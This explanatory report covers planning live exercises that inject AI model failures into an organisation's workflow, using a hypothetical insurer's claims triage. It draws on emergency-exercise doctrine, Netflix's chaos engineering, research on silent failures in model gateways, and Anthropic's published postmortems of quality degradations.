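# Injecting AI failures into live exercises with fault injection and degraded stand-in models

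## What a live exercise is and how organisations call AI services

A live exercise is a planned event in which people and systems carry out their response to a failure, instead of only talking about it. Organisations have long run them for fires, power cuts and cyberattacks. An organisation that depends on an artificial intelligence (AI) model can also make the model's answers late, missing or wrong under controlled conditions, and watch what its staff and software do. Engineers use the term fault injection for deliberately introducing a fault at a known place and time to observe its effects.

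In a live exercise, people and systems really act. The exercise can run in production, meaning the systems that serve real users and do real work, or in a copy of production, where it doesn't affect customers.

At a hypothetical insurer, twelve claims handlers sort about 600 new household claims in an afternoon. For each claim, a language model returns a short summary and one of three routes: pay at once, send to a loss adjuster (a specialist who assesses damage), or refer to the fraud team. The handler accepts the route or changes it. The model runs on another company's computers, and the insurer reaches it over the internet.

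### Talking through a response and carrying it out

*Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the federal doctrine for US emergency planners, sorts seven types of exercise into two families. Discussion-based exercises deal mainly with policy and plans, and a facilitator or presenter leads them. Operations-based exercises include a real-time response, such as opening communications or mobilising people and equipment.

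| Type | Family | What happens | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Discussion | Presenters explain a plan; the audience contributes little | The IT manager explains the fallback plan for the claims model |
| Workshop | Discussion | A group writes a plan or procedure | Handlers and engineers draft the steps for sorting claims by hand |
| Tabletop | Discussion | A facilitator presents a scenario and players talk through its problems | Managers discuss a card reading "the model has become unreliable" |
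| Game | Discussion | Players make decisions under set rules and face the consequences | One team plays the insurer, another the model's provider |
| Drill | Operations | Staff practise a single function against a fixed standard | The duty engineer switches the model off against the clock |
| Functional | Operations | Staff respond in real time, but usually only simulate moving people and equipment | Handlers and managers respond to a stream of messages about bad routes |
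| Full-scale | Operations | Staff respond with real resources, often alongside other organisations | The insurer and the provider respond together while handlers sort claims by hand |

Operations-based exercises are close to what "live" means here, but one type, the functional exercise, can run on messages alone. For example, a controller might phone the claims floor to report bad routes while the model keeps working normally. Such an exercise is not live in this report's sense, because only the people take part in the simulated failure.

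*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "test" for systems and "exercise" for people and plans. A test, such as cutting the power to a system, applies measurable criteria in conditions as close as possible to normal operation. An exercise takes place in a meeting room or a simulated environment. Corrupting a model's answers while handlers work both tests the software and exercises the staff, so an engineer may call it a test while an emergency planner calls it an exercise.

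In HSEEP, an inject is an event that control staff introduce to a player, on behalf of non-participating people or organisations, to drive an operations-based exercise. Grance and colleagues define a "message inject" more narrowly, as a pre-scripted message for participants. In this report, an inject is any planned event or piece of information that makes participants respond, such as a card on a table or a wrong answer on a screen.

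Controllers following HSEEP work from a master scenario events list, a timeline that includes each event's number, time, sender, recipient and expected response. The insurer's list might have a 13:00 entry to start altering the model's answers, with a handler expected to report odd routes to a team leader. It might also include a contingency inject, which controllers use when an expected response does not happen. For example, if nobody has reported anything by 15:30, a controller rings the claims floor as an angry policyholder.

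### From the claims screen to the model and back

Several pieces of software connect an insurance claims handler's screen to the model. The insurer's own application builds a request from instructions, the claim and the relevant policy wording. It sends the request through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests between programs. The request often passes through a gateway before it reaches the model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway as a proxy between an application and the companies that supply models. It gives a customer one key and one bill for many models, and it can spread requests among them.

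*Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a typical route. The request goes from the client through the gateway to a filter that inspects the prompt, and then to the engine that runs the model. The answer returns through the filter, which inspects the output, and then through the gateway, which puts it in a standard form. The paper is a working draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards, and has no authority as a standard. Another IETF draft, *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), uses "compound system" for a larger arrangement that adds document retrieval, tools and the logic that coordinates them.

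The people running an exercise at the insurer could introduce a fault at any of six points:

1. In the application, which could leave part of the claim out of the request. Most language models keep nothing between requests, so the application has to send the whole history of a conversation each time.
2. At the gateway, which could delay a response, drop it, alter it, or pass the request to a different model.
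3. In the filter, which could block honest claims because they mention arson.
4. At the provider's API or in the model itself. The insurer has no access to the provider's computers, so it would have to imitate this fault from its own side of the connection, or arrange for a worse model to answer.
5. In a tool, meaning a program that looks something up or does something for the model. The policy search could return last year's wording.
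6. On the review screen, where the handler could see a different route from the one the model returned.

The position of the monitor matters as much as the position of the fault. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) distinguishes the fault injection point from the observation point, where a monitor samples requests and responses. If the insurer's monitor reads answers at the gateway but the exercise alters them on the review screen, even a good monitor will keep recording sound answers. If the exercise instead makes the model return a route that does not exist, the output filter may remove it before it reaches either the monitor or a handler. Gaikwad calls this boundary masking. A result from one observation point does not carry over to another.

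### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to fault, error and failure, which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error.

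For example, a model might return "pay at once" for a claim that should go to a loss adjuster, such as one for a burst pipe that has brought down a ceiling. That answer is the fault, and the wrong route it leaves in the claim record is an error. If the handler accepts the route and the insurer pays without an inspection, the claims service has failed. If the handler corrects the route, the error disappears and no failure follows. The human reviewer is what Avižienis and colleagues call protective redundancy, a part of the system meant to stop errors from becoming failures. One of the main things an organisation can learn from a live exercise is whether that part works.

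Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The wrong route is a failure of the provider's system, because the model gave a bad answer, and it enters the insurer's system as a fault from outside. In a chain of companies, each one's failure can become the next one's fault. Faults can also lie dormant, as when an outdated policy document does no harm until a claim depends on the changed clause.

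All of this assumes that somebody knows what correct service is. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification describes the system's purpose badly. Claims triage is vulnerable to the second kind of failure, since two experienced handlers can disagree about where to route a claim. This is less of a problem in an exercise, because the organisers choose which answers to spoil and can pick claims where the right route is beyond dispute.

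### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure produces an error or an alarm, while a silent failure returns a normal-looking answer that is wrong, or worse than usual. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) applies this division to gateways that serve several model providers. Its loud failures set off ordinary monitoring through crashes, timeouts or error codes, while its silent ones return HTTP 200, the web's code for success, and pass every standard health check.

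"Silent failure" can have a different meaning in older engineering texts. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a system that delivers nothing at all, which today would usually count as a loud failure. Their terms for today's loud and silent failures are "signalled" and "unsignalled" failures.

One case Pandey and Singh describe came from their own stress tests. A proxy kept the histories of many conversations in one shared store so that a backup model could take over if the main one failed. With five conversations running at once, almost all survived the switch intact. With 100, only about 28% did, because requests overwrote one another's histories and the backup model received fragments of other people's conversations. Every request still returned HTTP 200. At the insurer, a similar fault could put one policyholder's details in the summary of another's claim.

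The catalogue has only five entries, two of them for silent failures, and both its authors work for a company that sells a gateway. It explains how silent failures arise but doesn't show how common they are. Lin and colleagues offer broader evidence. They trained classifiers to recognise models by features of their answers, such as the number of reasoning steps, and then put 55 questions to each model five times through ten commercial gateways. When they called GPT-5 through its maker's own API, the classifier attributed 97% of the answers to GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that offered the model, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%.

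They also held 25-turn conversations in which the model had to remember a name and a preference. GPT-4o passed the final check in all five runs through the official API, but in two of five through one gateway. Lin and colleagues could not see inside the gateways, so they present these gaps as signs, not proof, of a substituted model or a shortened conversation history. The services may also have changed since they were tested. Still, a customer of the worst gateway would have received fluent answers and no warning that anything was different.

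The same event can produce visible errors for one party and none for another. Suppose the insurer's provider goes down and the gateway switches to a weaker backup model. The gateway's log fills with errors, which an engineer may not be reading. The claims handlers still receive routes and summaries as usual, though some are now worse.

### A card on the table, or an afternoon of wrong answers

The insurer could prepare for a silent failure with a tabletop exercise. The heads of claims, IT, compliance and communications sit down for two hours, and the facilitator hands out the card, which reads "the model has become unreliable". The discussion could reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to switch the model off, that the provider's contract lists no out-of-hours contact, or that claims and IT mean different things by "unreliable". The facilitator can also move the clock forward three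 weeks and ask about the claims the insurer has already paid, or what it would tell its regulator. However, the managers already know from the card that something is wrong.

The insurer could instead run a live exercise. It would load last month's claims into a copy of its claims system and ask the handlers to work through them as usual. At one o'clock a control team, the few people who know about the test and can stop it, would start altering one in twelve of the AI service's routes without telling the handlers. By the end of the afternoon about 50 of the 600 routes would have been wrong, roughly four for each handler.

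Four wrong answers in an afternoon are easy to miss. Suppose each handler examines ten claims closely and accepts the other 40 at a glance. If the wrong answers fall at random, the chance that all ten are sound is (11/12)¹⁰, or about 42%. Around five of the twelve handlers would then finish the day without closely examining any wrong routes. The other seven would have examined at least one, but each might take it for an ordinary model error and correct it without reporting it.

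The insurer could learn that afternoon whether anyone connects those slips and how long that takes, whether a report from the claims floor reaches somebody who can act on it, and whether the off switch works. If the handlers switch to sorting by hand, the insurer would also learn how fast the backlog grows. The control team would have a list of the altered answers, and could mark for each one whether a handler changed the route, reported the answer or let it through.

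## Chaos engineering and game days

A chaos experiment injects a fault to test a stated hypothesis about how a system will hold up. The insurer's afternoon of altered routes becomes one if, before one o'clock, the control team writes down the numbers for a normal afternoon and the numbers it expects once the wrong answers start. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short manifesto last updated in 2019, defines the wider discipline as experimenting on a system to build confidence that it can withstand "turbulent conditions in production".

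### The steps of an experiment

Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, describe the method as members of the team that ran it at Netflix, the video streaming company. Their worked example concerns the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Viewers can do without it for a while, so films should keep playing when it fails. With stopping and repair written out as separate steps, the experiment goes like this:

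1. The team chooses a measure of steady state, the system's normal behaviour as seen from outside. Netflix counts how many viewers start a video each second. The count rises and falls over the day, but so regularly that engineers can compare it with the same hour a week earlier.
2. The team states a hypothesis: with the bookmarks service down, starts per second will stay about the same.
3. It introduces a fault that could really happen. Here, every bookmark request fails for a small group of users.
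4. It compares them with a control group whose requests go through untouched. Netflix later built a platform called ChAP to split traffic in this way.
5. It stops at the planned time, or earlier if an abort criterion is met, meaning a condition fixed in advance that ends the experiment at once. Netflix may stop early if internal measures such as processor load look wrong, even when viewers have noticed nothing.
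6. It repairs any weakness it has found and runs the experiment again.

The hypothesis is that |M_E − M_C| ≤ δ, where M_E and M_C are the measure in the experimental and control groups, and δ is the largest difference the team would regard as normal variation. Choosing δ is hard, and *Chaos engineering*, a short O'Reilly book by Netflix engineers, compares it to tuning an alarm. The team also has to choose δ before the experiment, because anyone who can adjust it afterwards can pass any experiment. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of what practitioners have written about the method, likewise concludes that a team should agree on its hypotheses beforehand and not change them.

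Several other practices also put systems under strain. A load test raises traffic to find the point where a service slows down or fails. Fuzzing feeds a program malformed or random input and looks for crashes. In red teaming, people play the attacker and adapt as they go. With a language model, this often means searching for prompts that produce harmful answers. In the insurer's experiment, the control team supplies the bad answers itself, with no attacker involved, to study what happens after they arrive.

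A chaos experiment can include events that aren't faults, such as a sudden rush of customers, according to O'Reilly's book. It differs from random breakage because it tests a hypothesis. A team that pulls out cables just to see what happens will collect plenty of data without knowing what to look for in it.

The book also distinguishes tests, which check a property that engineers already know about, from experiments, which produce new knowledge. The distinction is less clear in practice. An experiment's hypothesis that "nothing will change" is also a yes-or-no claim, and by its tenth monthly repeat the experiment is mostly checking that old repairs still work. A more useful distinction is what they measure. A test of the bookmarks service would check the bookmarks, while the experiment checks whether people can still watch films.

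### GameDay and Chaos Monkey

Jesse Robbins, a trained firefighter, created GameDay at Amazon in the early 2000s. USENIX's *GameDay*, a report of a talk by Robbins, describes it as an exercise that builds resilience through large-scale fault injection across critical systems. Staff had a few months' notice that a data centre would go down, but did not know which one or exactly when. The organisers then cut power to a real facility and let people follow their usual procedures.

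For one exercise, Robbins scripted a fire minute by minute, and organisers posing as facilities staff phoned the operations team with updates. The power cut was fault injection, while the phone calls were injects like those an emergency planner would write. Such exercises can expose dependencies that nobody had planned for, such as monitoring tools that fail along with the systems they monitor. Other companies adopted the idea, including Google with its multi-day disaster tests.

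Netflix automated a much smaller failure. It ran its software on virtual machines, called instances, that it rented in Amazon's cloud, and any of them could disappear without warning. Its program Chaos Monkey deliberately shut instances down while they were serving real customers. According to *The Antifragile Organization*, an article about Netflix's methods, the program looked up every running service in a registry, made a random draw for each one once an hour, and terminated the instances selected. A service's owners could change the probability or opt out.

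Netflix ran Chaos Monkey only during working hours. *The Netflix Simian Army* (Netflix, 2011) explains that engineers would then be standing by to deal with any problem and could build automatic recovery for the next time, so that an instance failing at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would not wake anyone. According to Basiri and colleagues, the tool succeeded, and Netflix engineers came to design routinely for the loss of an instance.

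Chaos Monkey's hourly draw has no control group and no written hypothesis for each shutdown, so by itself it does not meet the later definition of an experiment. In *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, Hochstein (2018) divides the company's history along this line, into a first act when only Chaos Monkey was in use and a second act called "Chaos as experimentation".

The tools that followed covered harder failures:

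- Latency Monkey delayed the responses that one service sent to another. A dead instance is fairly easy to replace, but one that still works, slowly or only some of the time, is harder to detect. A very long delay could also imitate a complete outage without shutting anything down.
- Chaos Gorilla took out an availability zone, which is one or more data centres within a region. It could terminate every instance there, or leave them running but cut off from the outside.
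- Chaos Kong imitated the loss of a whole region. Netflix could not switch off Amazon's data centres, so it redirected customers to other regions as if one had gone.

Netflix introduced these tools gradually. In 2011 it admitted that much of its "Simian Army" was still an aspiration. When *The Antifragile Organization* appeared, engineers still ran Chaos Gorilla by hand, and Chaos Kong was a goal. By the time Basiri and colleagues wrote, Netflix was running Chaos Kong exercises monthly.

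### When people are under test too

A game day is a scheduled session in which teams respond to real, deliberately caused failures. *The Antifragile Organization* compares it to a fire drill, but says automated failures should become a "nonevent". Chaos Monkey could email a service's owner after each termination, but most owners left the emails off because nothing went wrong.

An automated experiment succeeds if the software handles the fault without anyone having to step in. A game day also tests whether people can notice the fault, work out its cause, find a colleague with the authority to act, and carry out a procedure they may never have used. Organisers can't repeat a game day every hour, because staff would soon learn what to expect.

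At the insurer, an automatic switch to a second model provider would suit an automated experiment, because the switch either works or it doesn't. Wrong routes need to be tested in a game day, because the twelve handlers are the main defence against them.

O'Reilly's book advises against running an experiment that the team expects to fail. If the insurer knows that reports from the claims floor go to an unread mailbox, it should fix that first. The book also treats monitoring as a prerequisite, since a team that can't see the state of its system can't draw conclusions from disturbing it. Monitoring is the difficult part when the experiment involves a model's answers.

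### A perfect count of worse answers

Starts per second suits Netflix because people subscribe to watch. By design, it does not reflect smaller losses. If the service that personalises film suggestions fails, everyone gets a standard list, and the experiment succeeds as long as they keep pressing play. An early Netflix post, quoted in Coding Horror's *Working with the Chaos Monkey*, described the policy: "we degrade the quality of our responses to our customers, but we still respond".

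The failure that matters to the insurer is a lower-quality response. If 600 requests return 600 routes, the count of successful requests is perfect even if 50 of the routes are wrong. Pandey and Singh discovered that their proxy was mixing up conversations only because they were also running a benchmark of how well a model keeps up a conversation, and its scores dropped under heavy traffic.

A model can also turn an error into a believable answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied 22 silent incidents in a personal assistant built on language models. In one, a logging bug saved a web error page in place of the model's news input. The model then wrote an analysis of an invented "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The assistant sent the analysis out as a routine digest, and every automated test passed.

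A steady-state measure for such a system has to follow the quality of the answers. O'Reilly's book gives three things to weigh in choosing any measure: how closely it tracks what the organisation cares about, how much work it takes to collect, and how late it arrives. The insurer might compare its options like this:

| Measure | How closely it tracks correct routes | Work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
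| Requests that return a route | Hardly at all | None; the gateway logs it | Seconds |
| Routes that handlers change | Only as far as handlers notice errors | Little | Minutes |
| Score on reference claims with agreed routes | Closely, for the kinds of claim in the set | Days to build, then regular upkeep | Minutes |
| Marks from a second model acting as grader | Unknown until people check the grader | Moderate | Seconds to minutes |
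| A senior handler re-sorting a sample | Most closely | Heavy, every day | Hours or days |
| Claims that customers dispute | Partly; few people dispute an overpayment | Little | Weeks |

Reference claims look like the best compromise. Suppose senior handlers pick 100 old claims whose correct route is undisputed, and the model normally gets 95 of them right. The insurer runs the set every hour and raises an alarm at ten or more wrong answers. If errors are independent, about 3% of runs will raise a false alarm, or roughly one per 40-hour week. With one route in twelve altered, the average score falls to about 87, and each run has about an 85% chance of raising the alarm.

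Faults that are smaller or affect only some kinds of claim are much harder to catch. If a fault lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on a kind of claim that makes up a tenth of the total, average accuracy falls by only three points. A single run of the same 100 claims would then trigger the alarm about 28% of the time. The insurer could track each kind of claim separately, but with ten claims of each kind, one extra mistake lowers a score by ten points.

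Reference cases can also miss a fault altogether. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had worsened the answers of its Claude models. It admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation", as quoted by Willison (2025). In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about the company's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three separate changes, none of which affected the API. Reference questions sent directly to the API would therefore have scored as usual while users of the tool got worse results. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule, so users reported very different symptoms.

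For the insurer, this means sending reference claims along the same path as real ones, from the application to the review screen. The reference claims should also have the same length and attachments as real claims, and arrive at both busy and quiet times. The insurer needs to add new claims to the set whenever policies or customers change.

A grading model can cover far more claims than a fixed set because it needs no agreed answer. But it can fail in the same ways as the model it grades, especially if both run through the same gateway. It can also judge only the material it is given, so a grader given only the text of the invented platform crisis would have had little basis for marking it down.

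In Wu's study, someone reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while most of the 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing. The failures had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu studied one system with one human operator and included only failures that had got past the automated checks, so the 70% does not apply to failures in general. The result still suggests that the measure should include human review, even though it is slow. Privacy practices can also restrict human review. Anthropic reported that its own made the 2025 bugs harder to investigate.

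The monitors need testing too. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months and could never have raised an alarm. The assistant's developers now deliberately break the system to prove that each check fires. An insurer could do the same with its reference claims by altering a few of the returned routes and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

### A hypothesis that failure cannot pass

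Netflix's usual hypothesis is that nothing will change, but with silent faults, nothing may change even when the defences fail. Suppose six of the insurer's handlers receive altered routes and six do not, with 300 claims in each group. Handlers normally change 6% of routes, so the control group makes about 18 changes. The fault adds 25 wrong routes to the other group. If its handlers catch all of them, they make about 42 changes. If they catch none, they make about 17, and a team measuring only the number of changes would report a steady system.

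The insurer should instead measure the final route, after the handler has dealt with the claim. It could hypothesize that the share of correct final routes will differ by no more than one percentage point between the groups. One point of 300 claims is three claims, so the handlers could miss at most three of the 25 wrong routes. The insurer must know the correct route for each claim it counts.

### ChaosEater

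Tools have long injected faults and collected the results automatically, but people still had to choose the hypothesis, plan the experiment and repair the system. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri, 2025) presents ChaosEater, a program that uses language models to do these tasks. It works on systems that run on Kubernetes, software that starts and restarts programs across a group of computers.

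ChaosEater reads the system's configuration files and picks measures of steady state. For each measure, a model writes a short script to read the current value, sets a threshold, and turns the script into a pass-or-fail check. Other models invent a scenario, such as a cyberattack or a Black Friday rush, and translate it into faults that an existing tool can inject. The checks run before and after the faults, and sometimes during them. If any check fails, a model looks for the cause and rewrites the configuration, and the experiment runs again.

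The researchers ran ChaosEater, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, five times on each of two systems with weaknesses they had arranged in advance. The first was a web server set never to restart after a crash. The second was a demonstration online shop with 29 configuration files. It had two copies of most components but only one of its front end.

| | Web server | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of model use per cycle | $0.21 | $0.84 |
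| Time per cycle | 11 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Runs that finished without a software error | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Runs that repaired the weakness | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Two outside engineers and three language models then reviewed one run for each system and gave every phase at least three points out of five. Kikuta and colleagues say the costs are obviously lower than those of human engineers, but they had no figures for people doing the same work. The dollar amounts cover only the fees for using the model, at September 2024 prices.

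The test was also easy, since a missing restart and a missing second copy are both visible in the configuration files. A longer version, *Fully Automating Chaos Engineering with Large Language Models* (2025), acknowledges that ChaosEater fails to find hidden problems in systems that are already fairly resilient. It also restricts the tool to development environments, partly because it could be used to attack live services. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might find more problems.

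A stronger model alone would not solve the insurer's problem, because the result depends on what the checks measure. In both case studies, one steady state required enough copies of a program to be running. A sample script in the paper checks that a website returns code 200 and answers 95% of requests within half a second. A claims model that sent every burst-pipe claim to the fraud team could pass these checks. Before ChaosEater could test for that error, someone at the insurer would have to give it claims with known right answers.

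## Fault models for language-model services

A fault model states what goes wrong, how large the fault is, how it changes over time and whom it affects. A description such as "the claims model gives bad answers" is too vague to build an experiment from, because one engineer might spoil one answer in a hundred for a week and another might spoil every answer for ten minutes.

Some research tools already treat these as separate settings. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) presents LLMFI, an injector that disturbs the calculations inside a language model. Separate components set the fault's type, its location in the model and its timing. The insurer couldn't use LLMFI because the insurer's model runs on another company's computers. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes an injector that works outside the model, on the traffic between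 the model and its tools. It has separate settings for what fails, how long the failure persists and where it applies.

### Content, timing and persistence

Avižienis and colleagues divide failures into content failures, where the information delivered is wrong, and timing failures, where it arrives too early or too late. For example, a wrong route is a content failure, while a correct route that appears after the handler has given up waiting is a timing failure. They also separate consistent failures, which look the same to every user, from inconsistent ones, where some users may still receive correct service.

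For the time course, Iannillo and colleagues use three standard terms:

- A permanent failure recurs on every call until someone fixes it. The insurer's policy search has an expired password, and every search fails until an engineer renews it.
- A transient failure is brief and clears up without help. One search times out, and the next one works.
- An intermittent failure comes and goes in bursts. Searches fail for a few minutes whenever another program copies the policy database.

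These terms describe what a user of the service sees, which can differ from the state of the underlying defect. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty chips in model training, describes permanent hardware defects that corrupt only some operations and therefore look intermittent at the software level. It gives each defect a rate r, the probability that it does visible damage in a given training step. At r = 1 the defect corrupts every operation it can affect, and at a very low r its effects are rarely visible. The insurer's outdated policy document would look intermittent for a similar reason.

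### A draft vocabulary for model behaviour

"Content failure" covers everything from a misspelt name to an invented accident. Gaikwad's draft on fault detection has narrower terms. Each of its fault classes corresponds to an indicator, which is a rate that a monitor can track.

| Fault class | What changes | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal shift | The share of requests that the model declines | The model refuses to summarise claims that mention an injury |
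| Groundedness degradation | The share of answers that the supplied material does not support | A summary mentions a second leak that the customer never reported |
| Policy filter degradation | The share of answers that break a declared policy and still get out | Summaries include medical details that the filter should remove |
| Version-scoped degradation | Any of the above, in one model version while others stay normal | Only the handlers on the newest version see more refusals |

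The magnitude of a fault is the absolute change in the rate. If the model normally declines 1% of claims and the exercise raises that to 6%, the magnitude is five percentage points.

The draft is one author's work in progress, dated August 2026 and due to expire in February 2027. Gaikwad wrote it for laboratory tests of monitoring software, isolated from production, but the insurer would also use its terms to test people. The draft has no class for late answers and no obvious class for a wrong route, which is not a refusal and may not contradict anything in the claim. Gaikwad leaves the list of classes open, so the insurer could add a "route error shift", measured as the share of claims with a wrong route.

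The draft also defines three fault profiles, which describe how the magnitude varies over time. A step applies the full magnitude at once and holds it. A ramp raises it steadily from zero. An intermittent profile switches between full magnitude and normal behaviour on a fixed cycle. If the insurer's 600 claims arrive evenly between 13:00 and 17:00, each profile can produce the same 50 wrong routes:

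| Profile | Share of routes altered | 13:00–14:00 | 14:00–15:00 | 15:00–16:00 | 16:00–17:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 in 12 throughout | 12–13 | 12–13 | 12–13 | 12–13 |
| Ramp | From zero to 1 in 6 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 22 |
| Intermittent | 1 in 4 for the first 20 minutes of each hour | 12–13 | 12–13 | 12–13 | 12–13 |

With the ramp, half of the wrong routes arrive after 15:50, when little time remains to react. The hourly check on reference claims could miss the intermittent fault entirely, because a check that runs at half past each hour would always fall between bursts.

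### Whether the cause matters

Gaikwad's central claim is that a fault "is not defined by its cause". For benchmarking, Gaikwad treats two faults as equivalent if they shift the same indicator by the same amount, whatever caused them. Avižienis and colleagues, by contrast, use "fault" to mean the cause itself.

Gaikwad's definition is practical for testing a monitor, because a monitor that tracks the refusal rate can respond only to that rate. It also suits the insurer, which can only imitate the effects of a fault at its provider. *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026), a companion draft on test procedures, allows any mechanism that shifts the declared indicator by the declared amount at the declared time.

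The definition works poorly when two faults have the same error rate but distribute the errors differently across claims. Suppose 60 of the 600 claims are for burst pipes. In one version of the exercise, the control team spoils 50 routes at random. In the other, it spoils 50 of the 60 burst-pipe routes and no others. Both faults add 8.3 percentage points to the overall error rate, so monitoring that rate should not distinguish them.

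If a handler looks closely at two burst-pipe claims, the chance that both were routed wrongly is about 0.7% with the scattered fault and 69% with the concentrated one. A handler who sees the same mistake twice is much more likely to report it than one who sees a single odd route. The insurer could also work around the concentrated fault by sorting burst-pipe claims by hand and using the model for the rest, whereas a scattered fault leaves no part of the model's work that it can trust.

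The reference claims might also miss the concentrated fault, because the set includes only undisputed claims and burst-pipe claims are often disputed. If only two of the 100 are burst-pipe claims, the score can fall by at most two points instead of about eight.

This example is a reason to avoid relying on the overall rate, but it doesn't show that a fault model must include the cause. If the control team chose "wrong routes among burst-pipe claims" as its indicator, the two faults would have magnitudes of about 8 and 83 points and would be easy to tell apart. The draft's version-scoped class already narrows a fault in this way, to one version of a model. The insurer's fault model needs a similar line listing which claims and handlers the fault affects, but it can leave out why the model misroutes burst-pipe claims.

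The cause also matters because staff who suspect a fault try to find it. They read logs, restart programs and phone the provider, and the cause determines which of these helps. A real cause also tends to leave traces in more than one place. One of the bugs behind the Claude Code complaints of 2026 made the model forgetful, and Anthropic believes it also made customers use up their allowances faster than expected. An injected fault that changes only one indicator doesn't give investigators this kind of additional clue.

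Research on ordinary software supports this. *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, a study of components written in C and C++, found that the errors engineers traditionally inject do not accurately imitate real bugs. It recommends richer errors, including crashes, larger amounts of corrupted data, and corruption that the component does not report. For the insurer, this means choosing a hypothetical cause for the fault and working out what else that cause would change.

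### Five layers, loud or silent

In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh combine their loud-or-silent division with the layer where a failure starts. The resulting grid has five layers and these entries:

| Layer | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Network and transport | One slow operation freezes the whole gateway | None |
| Streaming and protocol | None | The gateway mixes up separate tool calls |
| State and session | None | Conversations overwrite one another |
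| Model behaviour | None | None |
| Governance and cost | A faulty counter makes the gateway refuse all requests; many programs retry at the same moment | None |

The mixed-up tool calls show how a silent failure can later produce an error that points to the wrong cause. The gateway gave every call the number zero, so the receiving program joined the details of separate calls into one unusable string. No error appeared until the next turn of the conversation, when the program reported malformed data and a developer went looking for a network fault. The retry failure was visible from the start. After a brief fault at the provider, 100 programs retried at the same fixed interval, overloaded the provider each time, and permanently lost a quarter of their requests.

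Pandey and Singh found no entry for the model-behaviour layer, which covers invented facts, gradual drift and unannounced switches to a smaller model. Their catalogue includes only reports of a specific failure with a lasting primary source and a fully explained mechanism. Complaints that a model has "got worse" rarely meet those conditions, because the symptoms are diffuse and hard to tell from normal variation. Pandey and Singh call the empty row "a legitimate finding, not a gap in our survey".

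That is only partly convincing. Besides running their own stress tests, they searched the public issue trackers of three gateways, which are unlikely to fully explain a fault inside a provider's model. They also state that no layer is exclusively loud or silent, but every layer with entries in their grid is one or the other. The grid is still useful as a checklist for exercise planners.

### Two incidents at Anthropic

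Anthropic's postmortems, its published accounts of what went wrong, supply some of the evidence missing from that row. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, describes the serving bugs of August and September 2025 for the company. Its 2026 postmortem covers three changes to the Claude Code product. Together they document six faults:

| Fault | What went wrong | What it affected | Dates |
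|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September 2025; full fix by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and errors in code | Some answers from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 August 2025, for three to eight days |
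| Compiler bug | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | From 25 August 2025; fixes on 4 and 12 September |
| Lower effort | The default amount of reasoning fell from high to medium | Users who kept the default, which was most of them | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| Lost reasoning | The model's earlier reasoning vanished on every turn | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
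| Word limits | A new instruction capped the length of answers | Three models; one evaluation fell by 3% | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

The misrouting gives a realistic range for magnitude. Of the insurer's 600 requests, 0.8% would be about five and 16% would be 96, so the planned 50 is within the range. However, Anthropic's percentages are for requests sent to the wrong server, some of which may not have produced a wrong answer, so they are only an upper limit on the share of answers the misrouting damaged.

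They also don't show how unevenly the fault was distributed. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, but at Amazon's Bedrock service, which also offers Claude, the peak was 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Routing was "sticky", so a follow-up message was likely to go to the same wrong server. At the insurer, a 16% fault spread evenly over requests would give each of the twelve handlers about eight misrouted claims. If each handler instead stayed on one server all afternoon, about two would have every claim misrouted and the other ten would have none. There would be a 12% chance (0.84¹²) that no handler was affected.

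The faults lasted between three days and six weeks, far longer than an exercise can run. Misrouting stayed near its initial level for more than three weeks, until a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it much worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, indicates that the company opened an investigation only in early September, about a month after the bug began. An afternoon exercise has to leave out the slow start or compress it into a short ramp-up.

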